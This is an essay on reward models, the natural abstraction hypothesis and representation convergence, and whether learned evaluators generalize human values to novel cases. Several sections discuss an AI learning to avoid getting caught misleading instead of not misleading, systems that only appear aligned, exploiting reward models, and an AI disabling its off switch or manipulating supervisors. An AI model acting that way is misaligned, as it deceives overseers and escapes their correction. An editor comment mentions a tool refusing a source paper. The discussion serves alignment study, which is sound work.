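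Part of the explanation is that the reward models typically preferred low-perplexity answers, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. Good answers are often probable because their writers tend to be clear and correct, so this preference helps on many subjects, but probability is only correlated with quality. The reward models often failed when an instruction offered the answering model $100, or a free personal trainer, for a wrong answer. Methods that drew directly on the models' internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still scored at or below chance on 6 of 15 tests designed to expose particular errors.

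Representing a concept also doesn't determine how much weight a reward model gives it. Llama, Gemma and Qwen presumably all represent both love and freedom, but they rank the two differently. In the example of the smiling woman, pretraining could help by making "is better off" easy to select, but it doesn't help in this way when a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near an aging parent, because both answers appeal to something people value. If the preference data seldom cover such choices, the ranking comes largely from the base model.

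People have unlabeled preferences too, such as a baby's liking for sweetness, but evolution shaped those because they helped survival. A base model's preference for "Freedom" has no comparable function. It probably reflects which answers were likely given the text its developers trained it on, and frequent praise in text is only loosely related to what the model's users would want.

A small preference in a reward model can have a large effect once developers train another model on its scores. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the one about independence 0.4 higher. Under the standard preference formula, this difference corresponds to about a 60 percent chance that the answer about independence is preferred. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the odds of the language model giving that answer grow by a factor of e^(β × 0.4), where β is how strongly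 training optimizes for reward. If β is 10, the factor is about 55, so a language model that began with no preference would give the answer about independence 98 percent of the time.

<!-- For the editor: I left out S9 and the background forum post by the same authors, because the tool that refused this paper said not to use it or look for it elsewhere. The expert survey and the details of the stability and efficiency measures are therefore missing; the one sentence on Soligo and colleagues rests on S12. -->

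## Do different learners form the same abstractions?

Pretrained language models learn from text that people wrote, so it is unsurprising that they represent many of the concepts people use. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the much stronger claim that almost any capable learner in our world would arrive at similar concepts, because some summaries of the world are far more useful than others. If it is true, even a learner with a very different design and history would have something like our concepts of a tree, a gear or a person, and those concepts would be available for it to track when its training labels fit several concepts.

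### Three claims in one hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One of his examples is a gear. It contains a huge number of moving atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. An abstraction in this sense is a short summary of part of the world that keeps the information that matters far away and drops everything else. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

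- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that matters far away.
- **Convergence:** many different kinds of learners find and use roughly the same summaries.
- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

Each of these claims could be true while the next is false. There might be so many compact summaries of the world that each learner finds different ones. Or most learners might form the same concepts while people, with their particular senses and needs, use others.

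Abstractability has support from physics. If perfectly elastic balls bounce around in a box, the slightest uncertainty about where they started grows with every collision, until their positions are unpredictable. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction, because they stay the same. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes a general result, the telephone theorem, which says that the only information that survives over a long distance is information that each step along the way passes on almost perfectly. The theorem does not show that little information survives, and Wentworth has conceded that he once claimed too much on this point.

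As evidence for convergence, he points out that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, so they must already favor a small set of candidate concepts. But all babies have human brains, so their agreement on concepts is weak evidence about other kinds of learners.

### What makes a summary natural

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a quantity that a learner uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as a temperature or a disease. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and call the latent Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

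Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that once you know Λ, knowing one part no longer helps you predict the other. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either part alone. H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container almost meets both conditions. Measuring any sizable region gives nearly the same temperature. Once you know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region don't help you predict the motions in a distant one.

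Real cases rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about Λ that can remain when only one of the two parts is known. The mediation error, ε_med, measures in bits how far the two parts are from being independent given Λ.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

Suppose you have a coin of unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips and X₂ the next 1,000. If the first batch has 700 heads, you should expect about 700 in the second, so the batches are not independent. But if you already know that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. The bias therefore satisfies mediation exactly.

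The bias satisfies redundancy only roughly. A batch with 700 heads suggests a bias between about 0.67 and 0.73, and no finite number of flips can determine it exactly. If you round the bias to the nearest tenth, you can usually recover the rounded value from either batch, but the batches are no longer quite independent given that value. For example, if you know only that the bias rounds to 0.7, 740 heads in the first batch should make you expect more than 700 in the second. Finer rounding removes more of this dependence but makes the value harder to recover.

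The example uses large batches because a single flip gives almost no information about the bias. If each of the 2,000 flips were a separate part, redundancy would fail.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the redundancy error for a cruder summary: whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. You can nearly always work this out from the second batch unless the coin's bias is close to one half. Averaged over all possible biases, the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips, so batches a hundred times as large would reduce it to about 0.006 bits. But this summary is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. Coins that land heads 60 percent and 90 percent of the time both usually produce more heads than tails, so knowing which side was more common leaves much of the correlation between the batches unexplained.

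### When one learner's latent fixes another's

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose that Bob's latent left two possible values for Alice's. By redundancy, either part of the data would reveal the right one. Bob could then learn the value from X₁ and use it to predict something about X₂. But Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so once he knows its value, X₁ cannot help him predict X₂. His latent must therefore already determine the value of Alice's.

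Nothing less is enough, because Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, though it is clumsy, like explaining a coin by listing its first 1,000 flips. Bob must then be able to work out Alice's latent from X₁. He could also have used X₂, so he must be able to work it out from X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately:

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

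where ε_med is the error in Bob's mediation and ε_red is the error in Alice's redundancy. In the coin example, let Bob's latent be the bias and let Alice's summary be the majority in the first batch. Bob's mediation error is 0, so he can work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each determines the other.

This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions about the two parts and agree on how to divide the data into them. A natural latent must also exist, and many systems have none. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to use natural latents, since a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, but they give only an informal argument that learners will do this.

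Even if Bob's latent determines Alice's concept, the concept may be impractical to extract, just as an encrypted message determines the original but can't be read without the key. This matters for a learned evaluator because a network is unlikely to fit its labels with a concept that it contains only in a hard-to-extract form.

### Testing convergence with pictures and captions

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from comparing vision models with language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported that as both kinds of model get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. The paper proposed that models are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality.

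The test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each picture-caption pair, the researchers listed the ten other pairs that each model represented as most similar to it, then counted how many appeared on both lists. Two unrelated models would share about 1 percent of these neighbors by chance. More capable language models shared more neighbors with the vision models.

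In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with much larger collections. They also used longer captions and other measures on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs.

| What they compared | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA), 1,024 items to choose from | Shared neighbors among the ten nearest | 13.5% |
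| The same models, 15 million items to choose from | Shared neighbors among the ten nearest | 0.8% |
| Vision and language models on ImageNet | Broadest patterns of similarity | 83–92% of the agreement between vision models |
| Vision and language models on ImageNet | Full ranking of similarities | 51–58% of the agreement between vision models |

Agreement of 13.5 percent is well above chance, but the models share only one or two neighbors out of ten. Agreement falls in larger collections because they contain closer matches by each model's own measure of similarity. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way, two vision models or two language models still agreed much more than a vision model and a language model did. Agreement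 between vision and language models held steady when the list of neighbors grew in proportion to the collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

### Disputes about the measurements

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise when networks get wider, even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors deeper networks because they have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recorded how high the scores got by chance.

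They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was scored with a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 when it was scored by shared neighbors. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbors out of 1,024 is still a coarse measure, so even this result concerns broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) defend the original claim in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showing that correcting a best-of-all-layers score can itself remove an upward trend, so overall convergence remains possible.

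Captions may affect whether agreement between vision and language models keeps rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement levels off among recent ones when ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that agreement keeps rising for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. The two results are compatible, since Koepke and colleagues used the original short captions for this test. Even with better captions, vision and language models still agree far less than models of the same kind do.

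Similarity scores also don't show whether models use their representations in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested this more directly. For each word, it found the direction of change in a model's internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. It did the same for the categories of image classifiers. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, aligned most of these directions between language and vision models. The researchers also took the direction for a word from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the internal activity for one region of an image in a model that handles both images and text. That model then reported a different object in that region. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because adding the direction changed what the model did. However, models that handle both images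 and text have usually learned from a lot of text, so the two models were not fully independent.

### Shared data or a shared world?

Models might also agree because people build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.864 for networks with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so a high score between two language models can reflect their common design. Common design is a weaker explanation when one network processes pictures and the other processes captions, because two untrained networks would have little reason to match a photograph of a dog with the word "dog".

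Shared training data are a harder problem, because nearly all of these models learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. Some critics argue that the models are converging on human culture at a human scale, and that learners with other data would converge on something else. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis: models converge toward a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. On that reading, models with similar observations should agree, but we can infer little from the evidence about a learner with very different observations.

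This limitation matters less for people and current models, since both learn about the same human world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is overwhelming evidence that models represent data similarly, and includes the human brain among the systems that do. It also says researchers disagree about what the representations are converging toward. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared vision and language models on pictures with many possible captions and captions that could fit many pictures. The models shared subtle distinctions that also matched human judgments.

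None of this guarantees agreement on unfamiliar cases. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations may have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on others. This is the same underdetermination as before, but in representations instead of labels. For example, two models could arrange photographs of people in the same way but descriptions of policies differently.

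### What depends on the learner

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis have also argued, for example in *Abstractions are not Natural*, that a summary is natural only for a particular observer. A bat perceives a room largely through echoes, and a tick finds its host partly by heat, so the summaries most useful to them may not be the ones most useful to us. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but would learn it after a few encounters. They claim only that capable learners could acquire the same concepts, even if they don't all have them already. This weaker claim is more plausible but less useful here, because the labels a learner is trained on mostly select among concepts it already has.

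A learner's goals also affect how it classifies things. Some biblical texts seem to count whales as fish, while biologists count them as mammals. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that both groupings are natural and that whales lie near the edge of the fish group. Someone studying whales' body shape would do better to group them with fish, and someone studying their metabolism or genes would do better to group them with mammals. This explanation is consistent with the hypothesis, but it means that two learners with the same concepts can still classify a whale differently if their purposes differ.

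Wentworth also argues that an agent's goals affect which abstractions it forms less than one might expect. Most of what an agent could want to affect is far away, and little information travels that far, so agents with different goals must rely on the same few summaries. This is convincing for the speed of a gear, but less so for what a nurse and a thief would notice on the same hospital ward. Both need to know who is asleep, but only the nurse has much reason to notice who is in pain.

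The mathematics also depends on how you divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are either both near +10 or both near −10, with small independent wobbles. You can tell which side they are on from either particle, so the side is redundant information. But you could also describe the system by the midpoint between the particles and the distance between them. Then you can tell the side only from the midpoint, so it is no longer redundant, even though the two descriptions contain the same information.

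Wentworth replies that physics provides a preferred division, because things directly affect only what is near them and a learner's senses usually receive information from one place at a time. That rules out variables that mix five distant regions of space, but it doesn't clearly rule out the midpoint, which physicists routinely use.

The telephone theorem concerns what survives over unlimited distances, but most useful concepts matter only over limited ones. A gear's speed, for example, matters across a room but not in another galaxy. The theorem about Alice and Bob is better suited to such concepts because it has explicit error bounds and applies to finite amounts of data.

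### From objects to harm and fairness

Almost all of this evidence concerns things like dogs, cars and gears. Wentworth distinguishes the things people care about, such as other people or trees, from human values. He once estimated about a 70 percent chance that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and later raised that estimate to at least 85 percent. He is less certain that human values themselves are natural abstractions.

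The conditions for a natural latent suggest why "injury" and "harm" might differ. "Injury" is a good candidate because you can tell that someone has broken a leg from an X-ray, the way they walk or a doctor's notes, and the injury explains why these go together. "Harm" is a less clear candidate because it adds a judgment. Two learners could make identical predictions about a boxing match and still disagree about whether a boxer's broken nose counts as harm.

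Fairness depends even more on such judgments. Suppose two people earn $90 together, one working six hours and the other three. An equal split gives each person $45, and a split by hours gives them $60 and $30. If the person who worked less has three children to feed, a split by need might give that person more than half. A learner can easily represent all three rules, but nothing about the money or the hours shows which one "fair" refers to. Flourishing is similar, since health, pleasure and achievement usually go together but sometimes conflict.

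However, human judgments are also part of the world. People strike, sue and end friendships over what they consider unfair, so a learner trained to predict their behavior needs some model of what they mean by "unfair". A concept that would otherwise be arbitrary can become natural once enough people act on it. Human ideas of fairness are therefore very useful for a language model to represent, but if people use several of them, the model needs to represent more than one.

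People seem to share the broad outlines of evaluative concepts more than the details. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2001 that average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 26 to 58 percent of the money. Offering something was normal in nearly all of these societies, but they differed widely on how much. Offers measure fairness imperfectly, because a player may be generous only for fear of a refusal.

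Edmond Awad and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2018, from about 40 million decisions on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Participants around the world tended to spare people over animals and larger groups over smaller ones. They also tended to spare the young over the old, but this preference was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants volunteered through a website, so they did not represent their countries well.

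Moral views also change within a society, as opinion about slavery did between 1750 and 1900. They change within a lifetime too, as children come to give more weight to intentions. People's concepts of a dog or a tree change far less over the same periods. So even if learners converge on what happened to whom, they may evaluate it differently.

Agreement between people and models also varies. The GPT-3 models that Si and colleagues tested were much more likely to sort reviews by sentiment than to sort comments by toxicity when another feature fitted the examples equally well. This may be because toxicity requires a judgment about what counts as offensive, but the difference could also come from the alternative features used in each test. Models can also differ from one another, as the reward models did when ranking "Love" and "Freedom".

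## Would shared abstractions make judgments on abstract cases predictable?

If capable learners end up with many of the same concepts, an observer might hope to predict how a reward model will judge a policy that gives cleaner water to people not yet born, even if its training labels covered nothing similar. The model would already have a concept of people being better off, the labels would select that concept, and the model would use it to judge the policy. John Wentworth developed this idea in *Alignment By Default* (2020), where he asked whether ordinary training might produce an AI that values what people value. He found it plausible but gave it only about a 10 percent chance of working.

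### A model of values or a model of the judges

Wentworth argues that a simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict what the person does, so the person's values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could point to them. The same is true of a tree in such a simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks that learn only to predict often represent trees simply, for instance by the activity of one neuron. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction. He expects networks to represent human values simply too, because values are part of what makes people predictable, and he put the chance at about 70 percent.

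Any way of collecting labels measures something slightly different from what people value. Judges get tired, enjoy flattery and miss errors, so a detailed model of the judges would predict their labels better than a perfect model of human values would. Wentworth hopes that the labels are too noisy for the learner to work out these details. The learner would then do best by using the concept of human values it already has, which is easy to reach and fits the labels nearly as well.

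This requires labels good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal how the judges work. Wentworth warns that there may be no such labels. Even if the network represents values in a simple way, he gives this step only a 10 to 20 percent chance of working, which makes the overall chance 7 to 14 percent.

In the compression theory of simplicity bias, the window depends on how much pretraining shortens the description of each concept. In the earlier example, "is better off" took 400 bits to describe, plus 0.05 bits per label, and the model that also captured the judges' habits took 2,400 bits. Suppose pretraining reduces the 400 bits to 50, because the network already has the concept. "Is better off" then has a shorter description than "smiles", at 100 bits, from the start, and its total stays below that of the model of the judges for the first 47,000 examples. But pretraining text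 about people also describes tired and flattered judges, so pretraining may shorten the model of the judges too. If it reduces that model to 150 bits, the window ends after 2,000 examples, and if it reduces it to 50 bits, there is no window.

Noisier labels would lengthen the lead, because each label would provide less evidence about the judges. Each would also provide less evidence for distinguishing welfare from smiles, so if a network learns "smiles" more easily, noise would also keep it tracking smiles for longer.

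Besides the judges' habits, the evaluator might track what people say about values. A good predictor of people needs a concept of this, and probably a separate one for each of several groups. Since the labels depend on what people say, one of these concepts is likely to fit them better than the values themselves do. Wentworth agrees that this is why the approach will probably fail. Developers could try many training objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but this would also favor systems that only appear to.

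### Does good judgment extend further than skill?

Wentworth's argument holds only if the evaluator stays accurate in situations unlike those it was trained on. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI's capabilities generalize better than its alignment, meaning how well its values match what its designers intended. If so, an AI could remain competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong things. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024).

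Millidge notes that developers can often turn a language model into a reward model by adding one small layer, so judging outcomes seems to require little beyond what the language model has already learned. This is good evidence that the language model has the necessary concepts. But a small layer can also pick out the wrong concept, and it can inherit an unintended preference for "Love" or "Freedom". Millidge also compares judging an outcome to checking a proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a proof checker applies fixed rules, and an evaluator could have learned any of several sets of rules that fit its labels.

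Other reasons come from human life. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Adults also run into trouble more often because they can't bring about a good outcome than because they mistake a bad one for good. So people can evaluate unfamiliar cases quickly and confidently. But unlike a child's wants, an AI's judgments have to match someone else's intentions.

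Millidge also recommends caution, in which an evaluator treats anything it is uncertain about as bad, usually with little loss. But nothing about the smiling woman and the swindler would make a reward model that tracks smiles uncertain. A cautious model that tracks welfare might reject the water policy only because it is unfamiliar. Millidge accepts that a system can exploit weaknesses in a reward model if it trains directly against that model, particularly when the system is much more capable than the reward model.

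*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an August 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains why skills and values might behave differently. If flawed training data taught a model that answers to problems about logarithms usually begin with a 2, the wrong number would give a bad result when the model later simulated a bridge in a storm, and the model could trace the error and correct it. If the judges rewarded flattery along with kindness, the model could come to value making people depend on it. It might notice this desire and reconsider it, but it would do so by the values it already has, and no failed simulation would show it that the desire was a mistake.

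The same contrast appears in the example of the swindled woman. Her eviction will correct a model's prediction that she will be able to pay her rent, but it won't correct the model's rating of her loss as good unless somebody labels the eviction. The Goodfire essay adds that almost any training task improves general skill, even one full of bugs, but only carefully designed training favors the intended values.

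It also compares AI training to evolution. People compensate for inherited reactions that no longer help them, such as a rush of adrenaline during a math test, but they don't try to give up condoms just because condoms defeat the evolutionary function of sex. Steve Byrnes reviews this kind of comparison in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and considers it a poor analogy for AI.

Millidge may be right that AI systems will be able to judge outcomes much as people do, but they may not automatically act on those judgments, as the Goodfire essay argues. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* provides some direct evidence. It tests alignment midtraining, which trains a model on documents meant to shape its values, and compares the effects of aligned and misaligned documents. The two kinds of documents led to different behavior on tests close to the training material, but the gap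 closed on tests further from it, and there was no substantial difference in more realistic chats and agent tasks. OpenAI describes these as early results and hopes that other versions of the method will work better. The effect of the misaligned documents faded too, so the problem may be that the training was shallow, not that it taught the wrong values.

### When the correlate comes first

Wentworth's argument also depends on the intended concept being simpler than its rivals. Byrnes questions this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Suppose designers want an AI not to mislead people, and they punish it when they catch it doing so. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what others believe, so the intended concept isn't obviously simpler. Byrnes expects the AI to first learn to avoid getting caught, because people who catch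 a lie show their annoyance at once. If so, stopping the training early would not help, because the AI would have the wrong concept from the beginning.

The judge's mistakes also favor "don't get caught" over "don't mislead". Suppose 2 percent of the AI's answers are misleading and the judge catches half of them. "Don't get caught" predicts every label, but "don't mislead" leaves a 50 percent chance of either label on each misleading answer. Recording which label each of those answers received takes one extra bit, or 0.02 bits per label on average across all answers. The total is 200 bits over 10,000 labels and 2,000 bits over 100,000. Under the compression theory, the evaluator learns "don't mislead" only if that concept's description is shorter by more than this total.

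A language model may start with such an advantage, since people have written a great deal about honesty. Earlier training can strongly favor a familiar concept, as it did in models that sorted reviews by sentiment and ignored punctuation. But Byrnes is describing a future AI that learns from rewards as a brain does, without first learning to imitate human text. He thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate people, but he expects imitation to influence them less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

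A commenter on the essay doubted that an aversion to getting caught would matter much, because a capable AI would mislead people whenever that served its other goals. Byrnes replied that an AI could have both motives, just as a marathon runner might avoid stubbing a toe because it would make winning harder and also because it hurts.

### Why "flourishing" seems to extend so easily

Designers often state their aims in words like "flourishing", "helpfulness" and "human values". Byrnes thinks these words are less easy to apply to new cases than they seem, because they largely mean "good". Similarly, whether people call something a cook added to a dish "seasoning" or "contamination" can depend on whether they like it. When people consider whether a strange future society is flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it, so the word matches their judgment because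 it expresses that judgment.

An AI that learned the word from examples may have no such reactions. Byrnes suggests that in an unfamiliar case it might form a preference almost at random, or reject every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that it doesn't value, and so become indifferent.

A commenter on the essay replied that current models already handle many strange cases well. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations. Its moral intuitions come from some mixture of similar cases in its pretraining text, people's discussions of morality, and later training on a written set of principles. The commenter saw no clear reason why such training couldn't serve the same purpose as social instincts. Byrnes said that he might have been thinking about this part of his argument wrongly.

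His essay partly anticipates the reply. He accepts that a language model can sensibly say whether a science fiction scenario is an example of flourishing, but denies that such scenarios are new to the model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. His example of something truly new is today's world as it would appear to an ancient Egyptian. The commenter doubts that people judge such cases well either. Ancient Egyptians might think badly of us for not worshipping Ra. We may believe that they would agree with us after enough reflection, but we would believe that whether or not it was true.

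This dispute is hard to settle by testing models. Whoever writes a test case has to imagine it and judge the answer, and a case people can imagine and judge probably resembles something they have written about. Good answers show that a model has learned much of how people extend their concepts, which may be enough for many abstract cases. The water policy is probably one of them, since people have written a lot about public health and future generations. But good answers are weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought of. Also, a model that describes flourishing well in conversation might still assign rewards on some other basis.

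### Yudkowsky's two doubts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, doubts both that an AI would have the right concept and that training could make the AI pursue it. He would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects less agreement between AI and human concepts about actions, and least about concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on how much effort something takes, and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead classify problems by which of several methods solve them. Yudkowsky thinks the concepts of human values and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) also depend on the mind that uses them.

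Wentworth replies that, to predict people, an AI might still need a concept of what they find easy to understand, even if it never applied that concept to itself. Another reply makes a similar point about values. Knowing the right answer to a math problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. Similarly, a concept of what people value would help a system predict their clumsy attempts to explain it. This is a good reason to expect a capable predictor to represent human values somewhere. But people often choose differently from what they say they value, so the predictor may represent several versions of those values, and the argument doesn't show that it would act on any of them.

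Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably direct an AI toward the right concept, even if the AI has that concept. Wentworth shares this doubt and hopes for other ways of setting an AI's goal. The *Appendices* to an essay about AI takeover propose a test for skeptics. They would show that a pretrained model recognizes red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would approach something else, such as purple objects. According to the essay, most people would probably think this result very hard to produce.

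Small agents without pretraining have done things nearly as odd, such as looking for green light after training on yellow lines. But the proposed test is easier than the usual problem, because the training clearly favors red. If every red object in training were also round, a model that approached round objects would be much less surprising.

### Helping people without manipulating them

If "flourishing" is too vague, designers might aim for an AI that leaves people in control by helping them achieve their own goals, accepting correction and not manipulating anyone. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that these aims are simple only within a mistaken picture of human agency.

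In that picture, nothing causes a person's will, and people judge an action by whose will it came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the result traces back to Bob's will, so Bob has manipulated Ahmed. An AI overrides its supervisor's will if it disables its own off switch or talks the supervisor out of using it. But every human decision has earlier causes, such as hormones, upbringing and other people's remarks. The better a learner understands these causes, the less use it has for the idea of an uncaused will. It may then lose the distinction between manipulating people and advising them. People also draw this distinction partly by whether they like what happened, which makes it even harder to define.

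Byrnes considered several ways to define manipulation without an uncaused will, including these:

| An AI manipulates someone if | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| it changes what they would have wanted had it done nothing | True and useful information can also change what people want |
| it moves them away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection | That conclusion may not be well defined, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to respect it |
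| it aims at what they will end up wanting | To explain something difficult, an AI has to aim at what people will believe, which affects what they want |
| it stops them from acting as an agent, whose goals are easier to predict than the steps toward them | Someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them cleverly |

People manage to be helpful despite the mistaken picture, so perhaps an AI could too. Similarly, the moon seems to follow someone walking at night, but that doesn't stop anyone from planning a lunar mission. Byrnes doesn't find the comparison reassuring, because mission planners ignore the impression and use physics. An AI that became good at modeling people might likewise ignore its concept of manipulation when making plans. People who are good at influencing others often describe what they do as inspiration or leadership.

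One commenter replied that deception, at least, can be defined without a theory of free will, as giving someone a false belief that leads them to serve the deceiver's preferences instead of their own. Byrnes answered that he had raised free will partly to show that a precise concept of manipulation might not exist. The definition of deception leaves much of the problem unsolved, because someone can manipulate people by carefully choosing which true things to tell them.

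Max Harms, whose earlier work includes the first proposal in the table, would distinguish what people ultimately value from their plans for getting it. In his view, an AI could tell someone that a store is closed, which changes only their plan, but it should not tell them harrowing stories about pigs to change how much they care about them. Byrnes conceded that he may have overstated the problem with true information, but said he still doesn't know how to train an AI to respect this distinction.

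Wentworth thinks a precise concept probably exists. He argues that general intelligence works by breaking problems into smaller ones. If the process solving one subproblem could take over the others, the whole system would fail at anything complicated, so a capable mind must somehow keep its parts from manipulating each other. Byrnes doubts that minds divide into such separate parts. He gives the example of people who need to dry a sweater before going out. They don't ruin it in a hot dryer, because they keep in mind that they want to look nice. Wentworth replies that people often do lose sight of their larger goals, but he admits that his argument gives little idea of what the concept would be.

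Others think that people can settle unclear cases if the AI describes what it is doing and asks whether they consider it manipulative. A critic objected that by then the AI may already have influenced the people who answer. Another commenter suggested that counsel benefits the listener, while manipulation benefits the speaker at the listener's expense. This distinction is simple and doesn't require an uncaused will, but to apply it a learner has to know what benefits the listener, so it still needs the concept "is better off".

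### The water policy under three assumptions

The table below applies these arguments to a reward model that learned from scenes in which everyone who got help also smiled. The labels are the same in every row.

| Assumption | The smiling woman and the swindler | The water policy |
|---|---|---|
| The model shares human concepts, and "is better off" is easiest for it to learn | Bad | Good |
| The model shares human concepts, and "smiles" is easiest for it to learn | Good | No clear verdict, or good if the model counts smiles decades from now |
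| The model does not share human concepts | Unknown | Unknown |

An observer who knows that the model shares human concepts can rule out the last row, which removes a lot of uncertainty. In the earlier example with twenty yes-or-no features and a thousand labels, specifying one of the rules that fit takes 1,047,576 bits. If the observer knows that the model tracks one of eight familiar concepts, it takes only three. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because no learner would have reached most of the excluded rules. But the verdicts on the diverging cases depend on which of the eight concepts the model tracks, and the observer can't work that out just from knowing that the model shares human concepts.

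To choose between the first two rows, the observer has to know which concept is easier for this particular model. Even the reward models in *Helping or Herding?*, which probably shared many concepts, often preferred different answers when their pretraining seeds differed.

Shared concepts do make a verdict predictable when all the candidates agree. If a thief robs a man and the man weeps, both "is better off" and "smiles" imply that the scene is bad. The same is true of some abstract cases. A report of a flood that leaves thousands of people homeless and grieving describes both a loss of welfare and a lack of smiles. The observer can predict the verdict on such cases without knowing which concept the model tracks, but only if the list of candidates is complete. The mouse that sometimes went to neither the cheese nor the corner suggests that a learner may combine several tendencies instead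 of following one concept.

If the model doesn't share human concepts, the observer can still test it on many cases and look for patterns, as Brown and Young did with agents in mazes. The model might still behave safely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI's motives don't have to closely resemble human ones, as long as they lead it to behave safely in every dangerous situation it actually meets. That is less demanding than agreeing with people about everything, but someone still has to predict how the AI will behave in those situations.

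### When the intended concept has no answer

Whether the swindled woman "is better off" has a clear answer, even if a model gets it wrong. In other cases, the intended concept may not determine an answer. A concept usually has several characteristics that occur together, and people don't need to decide which matters most until they meet a case that has some but not others.

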